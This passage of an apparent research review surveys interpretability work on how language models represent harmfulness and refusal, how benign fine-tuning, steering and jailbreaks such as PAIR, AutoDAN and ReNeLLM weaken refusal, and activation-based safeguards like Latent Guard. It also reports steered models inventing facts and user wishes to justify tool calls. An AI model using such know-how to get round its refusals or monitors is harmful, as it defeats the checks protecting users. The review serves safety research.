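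The cake example is less informative because the model already answered "No" without steering, so a strong push towards that word could have hidden a change in the verdict. A reader of the researchers' post on the forum LessWrong made the related point that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the "refusal rate" in this task is the rate of "No" answers, and that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words associated with refusal. Without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", they expect a steered model would sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No". Asking for "A" or "B" would avoid the problem, since neither letter resembles a refusal.

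A later attempt to repeat the harmfulness result produced better evidence of a causal role for some models than for others. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that steering along a harmfulness direction reversed 33 percent of the verdicts of Qwen2.5 14B and 23 percent of those of Llama 3.1 8B. But in a stricter test on Llama, which compared the direction with a random one of the same length, the harmfulness direction reversed no verdicts and moved the answers towards "safe".

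*HARC* (2026) reports the separation between harmfulness and refusal in five model families and extends the analysis to tokens of the answer. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) studies conversations in which a user works towards a harmful request over several messages. Directions from the request's tokens separated harmful from harmless conversations more consistently than directions from the template's tokens, though the paper calls the two representations only "partially distinct".

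Activations at the request could serve as a safeguard if they indicate harm even when the model goes on to answer. Zhao and colleagues built such a safeguard, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether its activation is closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, it was 75 percent accurate with Qwen2, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. The refusal signal was weak in these jailbreaks, but the harmfulness signal remained strong in some of them.

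Latent Guard's advantage does not hold for ordinary harmful requests. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports that Latent Guard caught 57.6 percent of them at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, while Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2 percent.

### When refusal weakens and the request stays the same

Requests sorted by the model's response may also differ in ways nobody has labelled. Cao and colleagues instead kept the requests fixed and changed the model. Fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary, harmless data can make it refuse fewer harmful requests. The refusal rate would be the same whether the model had stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or still distinguished them but refused less often.

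The researchers applied their frozen probes at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template, where separation shrank. The eight original chat models had 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the 138 fine-tuned versions were trained on everyday instructions, programming tasks, school mathematics problems or medical exam questions. The researchers counted 84 of these versions as having weakened refusal because the share of harmful requests each complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

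The main measure was retention, a version's *d*′ divided by the original model's. At the request's last token, the AUROC was at least 0.9987 and retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in every version, including a version of Ministral 8B that complied with 91.7 percent of the harmful requests. At the template's last token, median retention was 0.87 in the versions that kept their refusal and 0.38 in those whose refusal had weakened.

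Across all 138 versions, the more compliance rose, the less separation remained at the template's last token (rank correlation −0.87, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). Separation at the request's last token showed no such relation (0.16).

The same contrast appears among requests to a single model. Positions are scaled so that the original model's average is 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones. At the template's last token, the harmful requests that a fine-tuned model complied with had a median of 0.39, and those it still refused had a median of 0.62. At the request's last token, the ones it complied with were still at 0.95.

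The size of the shift varies between requests. After one version of Llama 3.1 8B was trained on everyday instructions, the score at the template's last token fell from 0.65 to 0.01 for a request for tools that collect email addresses, and the model answered it. For a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home, the score fell from 0.97 to 0.30, but the model still declined, giving an explanation instead of its stock refusal.

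#### Is the change specific to harmfulness?

Fine-tuning trains a model to produce particular answers, and the model computes the first word of each answer at the template's last token. Fine-tuning on any data would therefore change the activations there and might make any frozen probe less accurate. To measure this general effect, Cao and colleagues trained a control probe to detect whether a request was longer than the median for its class, harmful or harmless. Because they used a separate median for each class, the length label was almost unrelated to harm.

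The table gives median retention for the control and several versions of the harmfulness probe. "Weakened" and "kept" describe what happened to refusal.

| Probe | Request's last token, weakened | Request's last token, kept | Template's last token, weakened | Template's last token, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, frozen | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harmfulness, refitted | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
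| Harmfulness, frozen and nonlinear | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Harmfulness, frozen, XSTest prompts | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Harmfulness, frozen, unseen sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Request length, frozen | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The length probe also lost separation at the template's last token, and lost more where refusal had weakened, so some of the change there is not specific to harmfulness. But the gap between versions without weakened refusal and those with it was much larger for harmfulness (0.87 against 0.38) than for length (0.72 against 0.58). In all eight models, every version with weakened refusal kept less of the harmfulness separation than every version without it. The length probe divided the two groups this completely in only two models.

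Refitting the linear probe raised the template figure from 0.38 to 0.67, so nearly half of the loss came from a change in how the activations encode the distinction, which a new linear probe can capture. Refitting could not recover the rest. The nonlinear probe, a small neural network trained on the original model and then frozen, lost less than the frozen linear probe but still lost about half of the separation.

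#### How far the sources of the requests matter

The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, a weakness Wang and colleagues also found in other probes. The final punctuation mark is especially likely to affect the request's last token. In Llorente-Saguer's data, every harmful request from AdvBench ended in a full stop and almost no harmless request from Alpaca did. Punctuation alone separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99 until he removed it. AdvBench also supplied 520 of the 720 harmful requests that Cao and colleagues used. They got the same contrast when they repeated their analysis on harmful and harmless requests with the same number of words, but matching word counts does not control for punctuation.

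XSTest is a better check because its harmful and harmless requests have matched wording. Separation at the request's last token was again almost intact. At the template's last token, separation fell much less where refusal had weakened, to a median of 0.80. In Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, the versions with weakened refusal kept slightly more separation than the others. The evidence that the request's activations still separate the classes is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the change at the template.

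The results on unseen sources also qualify the near-perfect scores. Even in the original models, the request probe's AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.96 when the harmless requests were ordinary ones, and between 0.67 and 0.93 when they came from the part of OR-Bench that sounds harmful. The original thresholds gave very different results at the two tokens:

| Requests from unseen sources | Flagged at the request's last token | Flagged at the template's last token |
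|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 27–51% | 97–99% |
| Harmless, but written to sound harmful | 1–6% | 47–83% |

Chat models tend to refuse the requests in the bottom row, so Cao and colleagues take these figures as a sign that the template's last token tracks the inclination to refuse, while the request's last token stays closer to the content. That is plausible, but the request probe also missed between 49 and 73 percent of the harmful requests, so part of the difference may be due to its threshold being stricter for unfamiliar text. Comparing the two probes at thresholds that catch the same share of harmful requests would remove this ambiguity.

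#### Decodable does not mean used

Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either token. The probes might detect a distinction that a model no longer uses, or never used in that form.

The results also do not show that the change at the template's last token causes refusal to weaken. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention at that token had already fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps, when compliance had risen by 9 of the 22 points it would eventually gain. This order suggests a causal link, but a common cause could also produce it if the probe's reading responds sooner than compliance does. Steering or patching the fine-tuned models would be a more direct test.

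### What a token's position reveals about its function

The evidence suggests that the request's last token carries mainly information about harmfulness and the template's last token mainly information about the refusal decision, but each token carries some information about both.

#### Harmfulness at the template's last token

With a probe at the template's last token, Cao and colleagues could distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones that fine-tuned models complied with, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. If that token encoded only the response, the two groups would look alike, because the models were about to answer both.

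Llorente-Saguer compared directions from two sites in four small chat models. One direction came from the template's last token, and the other from the request's tokens, using the highest value of each activation coordinate across those tokens. The directions were about 73 degrees apart, yet each still separated harmful from harmless requests at the other site, with an AUROC between 0.91 and nearly 1.

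Two directions at right angles can separate harmful from harmless requests equally well. Suppose harmful requests average 4 units higher than harmless ones on each of two coordinates, and each group has a standard deviation of 1 on both. Either coordinate alone then gives a *d*′ of 4. A probe finds one direction that works for activations collected in one way, but other directions may work too. Llorente-Saguer therefore describes such a direction as specific to the collection method, not as the unique feature the model uses.

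This weakens a common argument that harmfulness and refusal are separate, which is that their directions have low cosine similarity. Zhao and colleagues report a similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but the two directions come from different tokens. Changing the token was enough to make directions diverge in Llorente-Saguer's work, where two directions that both came from comparing harmful with harmless requests were 73 degrees apart, a cosine of about 0.3.

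Harmfulness and refusal directions taken at the same token can look alike because they were computed from largely the same requests. In the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of 0.977 between the two directions at the request. The model refuses most harmful requests, so the two directions would be expected to be similar. Even directions at right angles may not be independent. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that changing an activation along one direction can alter the effect of another, because the later layers are not linear.

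#### A site for whatever comes next

At the template's last token, the model may be preparing its next words in general rather than refusal specifically. Reblitz-Richardson asked models for moral verdicts as well as giving them requests, and computed two directions near the end of the template. One separated approving from disapproving verdicts, and the other separated refusals from compliance. The two directions were nearly orthogonal in OLMo 3 7B (cosine 0.10) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.08), so the same site carried either a verdict or a refusal, depending on the prompt. The separation was less certain in Qwen2.5 7B, where the cosine was 0.32.

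Activations at this site also vary in fewer ways. A measure called the participation ratio estimates how many directions share the variance. If *λ*ᵢ is the variance along the *i*-th independent direction, the ratio is

(Σ *λ*ᵢ)² / Σ *λ*ᵢ²

The ratio is 10 when ten directions have equal variance, and close to 1 when one direction has nearly all the variance. It was between 8.6 and 14.7 near the end of the template in four models, and above 33 at tokens within the text in the three models with a reported comparison. With so few directions near the end of the template, two unrelated ones can easily have a cosine of 0.4. Reblitz-Richardson therefore concludes that a small overlap with a concept there is not evidence that the concept is absent.

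#### Part of the decision at the request

The harmfulness signal at the request is probably more than a forecast of refusal. Llorente-Saguer found it in base models, which have had no refusal training, and found it just as strong (within 0.003 AUROC) in variants of the chat models that no longer refuse. Similarly, Cao and colleagues found that the signal stayed the same while refusal fell.

However, these tests measure only one direction in the activations at the request, and information about the coming response could lie along others. Cao and colleagues found that the activations at the request's last token moved during fine-tuning. The median movement was 0.54 times the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless request where refusal had weakened, and 0.31 times where it had not. The frozen probe did not detect this movement because it lay mostly along directions the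 probe does not measure. The movement may only reflect heavier fine-tuning, or it may include a change in what that token contributes to the decision.

On requests from unseen sources, separation at the request also fell slightly more where refusal had weakened (0.84 against 0.94). The average over all the request's tokens showed a similar small effect, with a rank correlation of −0.38 between how much separation it retained and the rise in compliance.

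A direct test would use only harmful requests and label them by whether the model refused. If a probe at the request's last token predicted refusal on new requests better than a text-only classifier, that token would carry information about the decision beyond harmfulness. Researchers could then copy the activation at that token from a refused request into one that the model answers, and let the model process the template tokens as usual. If the response changed but the model's answer in the "Certainly" or "No" task did not, the copied activation would have carried part of the decision without changing the judgment of harm.

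## Separating recognition from refusal by layer and component

The template's last token carries information about both the harmfulness of a request and the coming refusal, so choosing the right token can't fully separate the two. Another approach is to find which layers, and which parts of each layer, contribute each kind of information at that token.

Probing the residual stream layer by layer only partly separates recognition from refusal, because a probe can still read an early layer's harm signal 20 layers later, even if no layer in between used it. To find where a concept enters the stream, a researcher has to look at what each layer adds.

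### Measuring what each update adds

Each layer adds an attention update *a* and then an MLP update *m* to the stream *x*. Weng and colleagues measured three properties of these updates just before the first word of the answer.

Weng and colleagues first measured how well linear probes could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, with one probe using only *a* and another using only *m*. Each probe's AUROC indicates how much information about harm the update contains. They call this "recognition", but it only means that a probe can decode the difference.

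An update may contain information that the stream already had. The second measure, the gain in separability, therefore compares probes on the whole stream before and after the update:

- gain from attention: AUROC(*x* + *a*) − AUROC(*x*)
- gain from the MLP: AUROC(*x* + *a* + *m*) − AUROC(*x* + *a*)

Suppose the AUROC is 0.80 before the attention update, 0.90 after it, and still 0.90 after the MLP update. Attention's gain is 0.10 and the MLP's is 0. A probe on the MLP's output *m* alone might still score 0.85, because *m* can repeat information that attention has already added.

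The last measure concerns refusal. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring of possible next tokens to activations from earlier layers, as if the model had to answer at once. If *z*ᵥ(*h*) is the score that activation *h* gives to word *v*, the support for refusal is

*R*(*h*) = log Σ exp(*z*ᵥ(*h*)) over refusal words − log Σ exp(*z*ᵥ(*h*)) over compliance words

The refusal words include "Sorry", "cannot" and "I", and the compliance words include "Sure", "Here" and "Step". An update's refusal writing is the change in *R* when the model adds that update. Weng and colleagues averaged this change over harmful prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones, so an update that pushes towards refusal by the same amount on every prompt scores zero.

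With one refusal word and one compliance word, *R* is the refusal word's score minus the compliance word's score. Suppose that, for a harmful request, an MLP update changes the score of "Sorry" from 2 to 6 and the score of "Sure" from 5 to 4. *R* rises from −3 to 2, so the MLP writes 5. If it writes 1 for a matched harmless request, its selective refusal writing is 5 − 1 = 4.

### Early attention and late MLPs

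Weng and colleagues applied these measures to 18 pairs of base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They took their prompts from JailbreakBench, which matches 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones of similar structure. They trained the probes on 70 of these prompt pairs and tested them on the other 30. The matching removes many differences in style and length, though the harmful prompts may still contain more alarming words.

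In all 36 models, probes on attention updates had a higher average AUROC than probes on MLP updates, with the widest gap in the early layers. Early attention also made the two kinds of prompt easier to separate in the residual stream. MLPs barely changed this separation or slightly reduced it, even though their updates contained information about harm.

In all 18 post-trained models, MLPs contributed more in total than attention to writing refusal, and the largest contributions came near the end of the network. To check that late MLPs were not simply changing the scores of all words more strongly, the researchers repeated the measurement with 16 sets of control words. In post-trained models, MLPs contributed 4.20 times as much towards refusal as towards the typical control set, compared with 1.10 times in base models. For attention, the ratio rose from 0.77 in base models to 1.63 in post-trained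 models.

This order may not be specific to safety. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted and swapped layers in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models and proposed four stages of processing. Early layers combine neighboring tokens into words and names. In the next stage, the model relies heavily on attention and concepts become easier to probe, but its next-word prediction improves little. From about the midpoint, MLPs contribute more and turn those concepts into predictions, which the last layers sharpen.

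Refusal may therefore be one case of a general pattern in which early attention makes a concept readable and late MLPs produce the answer. The control words show that late MLPs promote refusal words over arbitrary ones. A stronger test would compare refusal with another meaningful choice, such as labeling a film review "positive" or "negative". If the same pattern appeared there, it would not be specific to refusal.

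### What changes in post-training

Post-training widened the gap between attention and MLPs, mainly by making harmfulness harder to decode from the MLP updates. It did not improve the probes overall.

The probes already worked on base models, but these models may have encountered refusals during pretraining. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that the base models it tested refused 15 to 48 percent of harmful requests. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also reports substantial refusal in Qwen base models and suggests that their pretraining data contains relevant examples. Half of Weng and colleagues' pairs are Qwen models, so the early harm signal in those pairs could come partly from refusals in the pretraining text.

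The MLP and attention contributions to refusal changed much more than decodability did. The MLPs' total contribution rose in all 18 pairs, while attention's rose in 12. The MLPs also offset one another less, as the ratio of contributions against refusal to contributions towards it fell from 0.78 to 0.32.

The writing towards refusal also happened in later layers in post-trained models than in base models. The last quarter of the network contributed a median of 23 percent of it in base models and 64 percent in post-trained ones. An even spread over the layers would give about 25 percent, so the typical base model showed no concentration in the late layers.

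However, only the post-trained models' inputs had used chat templates. Weng and colleagues therefore gave the base and post-trained models in six pairs the same plain text, which ended in "Assistant response:", and took measurements at the final colon.

| Model | Total MLP refusal writing, base | Total, post-trained | Share in last quarter, base | Share, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 6.2 | 25% | 23% |
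| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.9 | 14.7 | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.7 | 1.1 | 33% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.7 | 4.7 | 50% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 5.6 | 21% | 61% |
| Gemma 4 12B | −1.7 | 7.8 | 20% | 15% |

Total refusal writing by MLPs rose in every pair, so the increase is a robust effect of post-training. The share from late layers rose in only two pairs. This shift to late layers applies to models in their usual chat format, and it may depend on that format as much as on the changed weights.

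### Refusal writing during reasoning

Weng and colleagues also followed six Qwen models through their written reasoning. Harmfulness stayed decodable at every point they sampled, although the AUROC dipped in the middle of the reasoning. MLP refusal writing stayed weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, then jumped to a median of 16.8 at the start of the answer. With reasoning turned off, the median there was 13.9, so the jump doesn't require reasoning.

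The jump at the start of the answer is better evidence of when a model prepares the words of a refusal than of when it decides to refuse. The word lists consist mostly of words that open an answer, such as "Sorry" and "Sure". Halfway through its reasoning, a model is choosing the next word of the reasoning, so these words are unlikely to come next even if it has already decided to refuse. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* could predict refusal in another model before the reasoning began, which suggests that the decision can come before the answer.

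### Linking the two stages by patching

Measurements of separate updates do not show that attention's harm signal leads to the MLPs' refusal writing. Weng and colleagues tested this link with three runs on each harmless request:

1. They let the model process the request normally and recorded the final support for refusal, *R*₁.
2. They replaced the attention updates at selected layers with those from the matched harmful request. This gave *R*₂.
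3. They made the same replacement but reset the MLP updates at selected later layers to their values from the first run. This gave *R*₃.

The share of the effect that the reset blocked is (*R*₂ − *R*₃) / (*R*₂ − *R*₁). For example, if *R* goes from −4 (*R*₁) to 1 (*R*₂) and the reset brings it back to −3 (*R*₃), the reset has blocked 80 percent of the effect. The researchers also ran the test in the other direction, from harmless to harmful requests.

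Resetting any later part of a network might undo some of an earlier change. As a control, the researchers reset attention updates at the same later layers, using prompt pairs that had played no part in choosing the layers:

| Model | Effect blocked by resetting MLPs | Effect blocked by resetting attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.5% | −15.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.4% | −34.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 82.8% | 19.2% |

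A negative number means that the reset made the effect larger. The MLPs mattered more in all three models, and behavior showed the same pattern in two of them. In the main experiment, Gemma 4 12B refused 14 of 100 harmless requests normally, 58 after the attention replacement, and 16 when the MLPs were also reset. Qwen3 8B refused 11, 39 and 14.

In Gemma, resetting randomly chosen later MLPs blocked 84 percent of the effect in one direction, almost as much as the 87 percent blocked by resetting the selected ones. Many MLPs therefore seem to contribute to writing the refusal signal. The link was much weaker in Qwen3.5 9B, where the reset blocked only 19 and 11 percent of the effect in the two directions. When Gemma had written out its reasoning first, the attention replacement raised the number of refusals only from 8 to 9, perhaps because the reasoning remains in the context and may already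 have determined the answer.

*From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) studied attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention update. The researchers looked for heads that attend more to "bomb" than to "model" in otherwise identical requests, and found them mainly in early and middle layers. Swapping only those heads' outputs between harmful and harmless requests changed how strongly later heads pushed towards refusal. In five of six models, the swap closed 20 to 35 percent of the gap between the two kinds of request in one direction and 39 to 71 percent in the other. In Llama 3, it closed 1 and 18 percent respectively.

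The later components in that experiment are also attention heads, so MLPs aren't the only parts that write refusals. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found that the most influential refusal heads in its model were in the lower layers. Late attention can also work against refusal. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and Indian languages. In its last layer, a block of specialized networks that replaces the ordinary MLP pushes towards refusal, and an attention update pushes almost as hard against it. Halving that attention update made the model refuse 54 percent of the harmful requests it had previously answered.

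### Failures at either stage

If recognition and refusal writing are separate stages, there should be more than one kind of safety failure. To compare several kinds of jailbreak, Weng and colleagues combined their measures into two scores for each prompt, one for the harm signal in attention and one for refusal writing by MLPs.

ReNeLLM, which disguises a harmful request as a task such as completing code, produced the weakest harm signal. PAIR and AutoDAN, two automated methods for generating jailbreaks, left more of that signal intact. The model wrote a weak refusal signal under all three attacks. ReNeLLM seems to hide the harm from the model, while PAIR and AutoDAN seem to stop the model from acting on the harm it has detected.

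Harmless XSTest prompts that the models wrongly refused had a stronger harm signal than those they answered, though a weaker one than openly harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues had found that wrongly refused requests resemble harmless ones at the request's last token. The two findings are compatible, because a request can look somewhat more harmful than most harmless requests and still be closer to them than to the harmful group.

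Weng and colleagues then used the harm and refusal scores to decide whether to end a prompt with a reminder about safety, helpfulness or both. The average of three error rates was 30.3 percent with both scores, compared with 38.1 percent with the harm scores alone and 35.0 percent with the refusal scores alone, so each score evidently contains information that the other lacks.

### Decisions that have not yet become words

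All the results on refusal writing depend on the logit lens, which reads middle layers through the output vocabulary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that this method assumes an activation is already in the format the model's last step uses, and that early layers may organize information very differently.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that after layer 5 of a 12-layer model, the logit lens identified the correct next token 8.6 percent of the time, compared with 16.2 percent for a tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer. At the last layer, both scored 39.0 percent. Some information may not resemble any output word. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes vectors that make a model carry out a task even where the logit lens fails to find the answer.

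This problem is serious because refusal writing measures each update's contribution as the change in *R* from one state to the next, so the contributions of all updates add up exactly to the final *R* minus the initial one. If a middle layer computes the decision to refuse but stores it in a form that the output step can't read, *R* doesn't change at that layer. When a late MLP translates the stored decision into "Sorry", refusal writing attributes the whole resulting change in *R* to the MLP.

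Weng and colleagues tested three other sets of refusal and compliance words, and MLPs still contributed more than attention in 11 of 12 combinations of model and word set. That rules out many effects of word choice, but every set went through the same output step, which could itself affect the result. Better tests would be to repeat the analysis with a tuned lens or to look for the layer after which interventions stop working.

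Kompella and Mahajan have some evidence of the second kind. They added a harmfulness direction to Sarvam-30B's activations at every generated token when it was given harmful requests it would otherwise have answered. The model refused 93 percent of the time when the direction was added at layer 8, 80 percent at layer 10, 47 percent at layer 12 and 29 percent at layer 14. They infer that whether the model refuses or complies is settled around layers 11 and 12, although the largest push towards refusal words comes in the last layer.

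The decline could also be due to the size of the added vector, which was the same at every layer. The difference between refusing and complying activations grew from 13.7 at layer 11 to 81.7 in the last layer, so the vector was relatively weaker in later layers. Scaling it to the size of the activations at each layer would show how much of the decline remains.

An increase in support for refusal at a middle layer can also disappear before the output. When Kompella and Mahajan added the direction at layer 10 in a single forward pass, the logit lens showed that refusal words became more likely at that layer, but they were no more likely at the output.

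### What attention brings from earlier tokens

The other half of the result, that early attention makes harm detectable, follows partly from where Weng and colleagues measured it. They probed the template's last token, which is the same in every prompt. Before the first attention update, its vector contains no information about the request, so a probe there can do no better than chance. MLPs process each token separately, so information about the request can reach this vector only through attention, and the first gain in separability must come from an attention update.

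Attention at layer 10 may be passing on information that was computed earlier. Its inputs include the states of earlier tokens after layers 0 to 9, which already contain the outputs of the MLPs at those tokens. An MLP at the word "bomb" might have done the recognition, and attention might only have moved the result. Measuring the same gains at the harmful words would help distinguish these cases.

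*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), a study of choices involving pain and pleasure, perfectly distinguished the two using the attention output of layer 0 at the last token. Attention in layer 0 can only combine the vectors of individual tokens, so the words in the prompt must have been enough to tell pain from pleasure. Information read from an early layer at a late token may therefore reflect an evaluative concept, the prompt's vocabulary, or both.

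Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, copied activations from requests such as "How to make a bomb?" into matched requests such as "How to make a cake?", three layers at a time, and recorded which tokens and layers caused a refusal. Over 40 pairs, copying at the harmful word caused refusals in all layers, as one would expect. After that word, the effect was strongest at the next few tokens in the middle layers. It then weakened and recovered only partly at the last token. The effect also moved to deeper layers at later tokens.

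A profile of the last token alone would miss that peak. Hu and colleagues think the model constructs its refusal at the peak, but the copied activation might instead encode that the request is harmful, which the model then uses at later tokens to refuse. The experiment does show that something sufficient for refusal exists well before the template's last token.

Later tokens can probably use only some of this. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found through interventions that later layers have very little effect on predictions at future tokens.

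### Layer profiles of other evaluative concepts

Studies of truth, emotion and morality agree that the middle layers are often a good place to probe, but they differ on which layer is best. For truth, the depth at which true and false statements become separable depends on how much computation the statements require. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) separated true from false simple facts almost perfectly in early to middle layers, while statements involving arithmetic or counting became separable in much later layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found the clearest separation at layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B, but a weaker signal in the early and middle layers of Llama 2 7B.

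*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found that probes for emotion were most accurate halfway through Llama 3.2 3B and three quarters of the way through Qwen3 4B. In both models, accuracy fell slightly by the last layer, perhaps because that layer specializes in choosing the next token. This pattern fits the stages Lad and colleagues proposed.

Other results vary more between models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found that in Apertus 8B, the main direction of variation among emotions was almost unrelated to how pleasant people find them until halfway through the network, then came to match it closely. In Gemma-4-E4B, the match was best at 38 percent of the depth and soon disappeared. Pleasantness could still be recovered, but along a direction that changed with depth. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that moral concepts matched sparse features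 best around layers 15 to 19 in Llama models and closer to the first and last layers in Qwen models.

The choice of method can reverse the order in which concepts seem to appear. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) used interventions and found negative emotion in early layers and positive emotion in middle to late layers. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) used a vocabulary readout and found that positive words became readable first in four of six models.

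Studies disagree about where in a model harm separates from refusal. *HARC* reports that the harm and refusal directions are close together in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and furthest apart in the late layers. Kompella and Mahajan found them nearly at right angles in every layer of Sarvam-30B. The two studies used different methods as well as different models. Kompella and Mahajan computed their refusal direction by comparing refusals with compliant answers, which makes it less likely to include harmfulness.

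*Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) treats stages of processing as coarse descriptions, because different components change at different depths. The results on truth suggest that the wording of the prompt will also affect where a probe can detect fragility. The concept might appear in early layers if the prompt says "This is the only copy", but may appear only much later if the model has to connect a folder with an error message about a failed backup drive.

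## Finding out when the model decides

To show that a concept comes before a decision, we need to know when each occurs. Probes can show roughly when the concept appears. The decision is harder to time, because no activation marks the moment when an agent settles on deleting thesis_data. Even the jump in refusal writing at the start of an answer only shows when the model writes the refusal, which may be long after it chose to refuse.

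### Three ways to date a decision

One method trains probes to predict the model's eventual action. A researcher lets the model finish each run, labels the run by what the model did, and trains a probe on activations from each of several earlier points. The earliest point at which a probe succeeds is the estimate of when the model decided. But the probe may be detecting something in the request that makes the action likely, before the model has begun to choose. For example, it may predict a calculator call by detecting long numbers in a multiplication problem.

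A probe placed inside the reasoning may detect an answer the model is about to mention rather than its final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* recommends training another probe at the same position to predict the next answer mentioned, and checking that the final answer can still be read separately from that next answer. Some early answers pass this check, as on general-knowledge questions in Qwen3 8B, where the final answer was the dominant signal.

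In forced answering, the researcher cuts off the model's reasoning after a sentence, adds the end-of-reasoning marker and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and records the probability the model gives each possible answer. Repeating this after every stretch of reasoning shows how the model's preference develops.

Studies use different rules to decide from this record when the model committed to an answer. Suppose an agent's preferred actions after six stretches of reasoning are ask, delete, ask, delete, delete and delete, and that deleting is correct. *Drop the Act* (2026) dates commitment to the earliest correct forced answer, here after stretch two. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) dates it to the first correct answer that stays correct at every later check, here after stretch four. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*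 (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) dates it to the sentence that brings the largest single rise in the model's confidence.

The stability rule can only be applied after the model has finished, because a later change of preference would change the estimated time of the decision. The added phrase also pushes the model to answer when it might have kept reasoning, so forced answering measures what the model would do if stopped.

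The remaining method looks for the point after which interventions stop changing the outcome. Scalena and colleagues altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about competition mathematics problems, either up to the estimated commitment point or after it, and checked how often the model still gave its original answer:

| Share of numbers altered | Answer kept, alterations up to the commitment point | Answer kept, alterations after it |
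|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The answer depends much more on the text before the commitment point than on the text after it. Still, heavy alterations to the later text changed 28 percent of the answers, so the decision was not final in every run. The comparison is also uneven, because the model could still use the intact earlier reasoning when the later text was altered, but had no clean version to read when the earlier text was altered.

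Interventions can also show in which layers a model makes a decision. *For What Reason?* (2026) swapped activations between inputs to study how models distinguish a consequence ("so") from a contrast ("yet"). Swaps at the connecting word affected the output in early to middle layers, and swaps at the final token did so in later middle layers. Swaps in higher layers did not reliably flip the output. A test like this has to swap individual updates to the activation or swap activations at earlier tokens, because replacing the final token's whole activation in the last layer always replaces the answer, however early the model decided.

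### Tool calls that are predictable before reasoning

Probes suggest that models make some decisions to call a tool very early. Esakkiraja and colleagues' probes predicted tool calls just before the first reasoning token, with an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark. The AUROC was lower about 5 percent of the way through the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. Predictions made before the reasoning matched those made at its end more than 80 percent of the time.

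The researchers then averaged the pre-reasoning activations for runs with a tool call and for runs without one, and steered Qwen3 4B and GLM-Z1 9B with the difference between the two averages. The table shows how often steering at the strongest setting reversed the model's choice on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Each figure is based on 100 examples.

| Model and benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
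|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3 4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1 9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1 9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none of the choices, so the effect was specific to the tool-call direction.

Steering also changed the reasoning. One user asked Qwen to play the song "Baby Shark" when its only tool was a volume control. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play songs. With steering, it reasoned that the user might want the volume tool and set the volume to 100. Two language models classified such changes, and agreed on 58 of the calls that steering induced in Qwen on When2Call. In 53 of these, the steered model invented facts, default values or user wishes to justify the call. In the other five, it mentioned a constraint and then dismissed it.

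Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can encode an action before they deliberate in text, but their steering results support a weaker claim. They took the direction from activations before the reasoning but added it both while the model processed the prompt and while it generated text, so it could have changed the action by changing the reasoning. In Qwen, steering induced tool calls on When2Call 62 percent of the time with reasoning turned on and 29 percent with it off, which fits that explanation. Adding the direction only before the first reasoning token would be a cleaner test.

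The probes may also succeed partly by detecting whether a suitable tool is available. This is easy in BFCL, because requests with a suitable tool and requests without one came from separate sets. Comparing the probes with a classifier that reads only the prompt would show how much this contributes to their AUROC.

### Moves that take shape during reasoning

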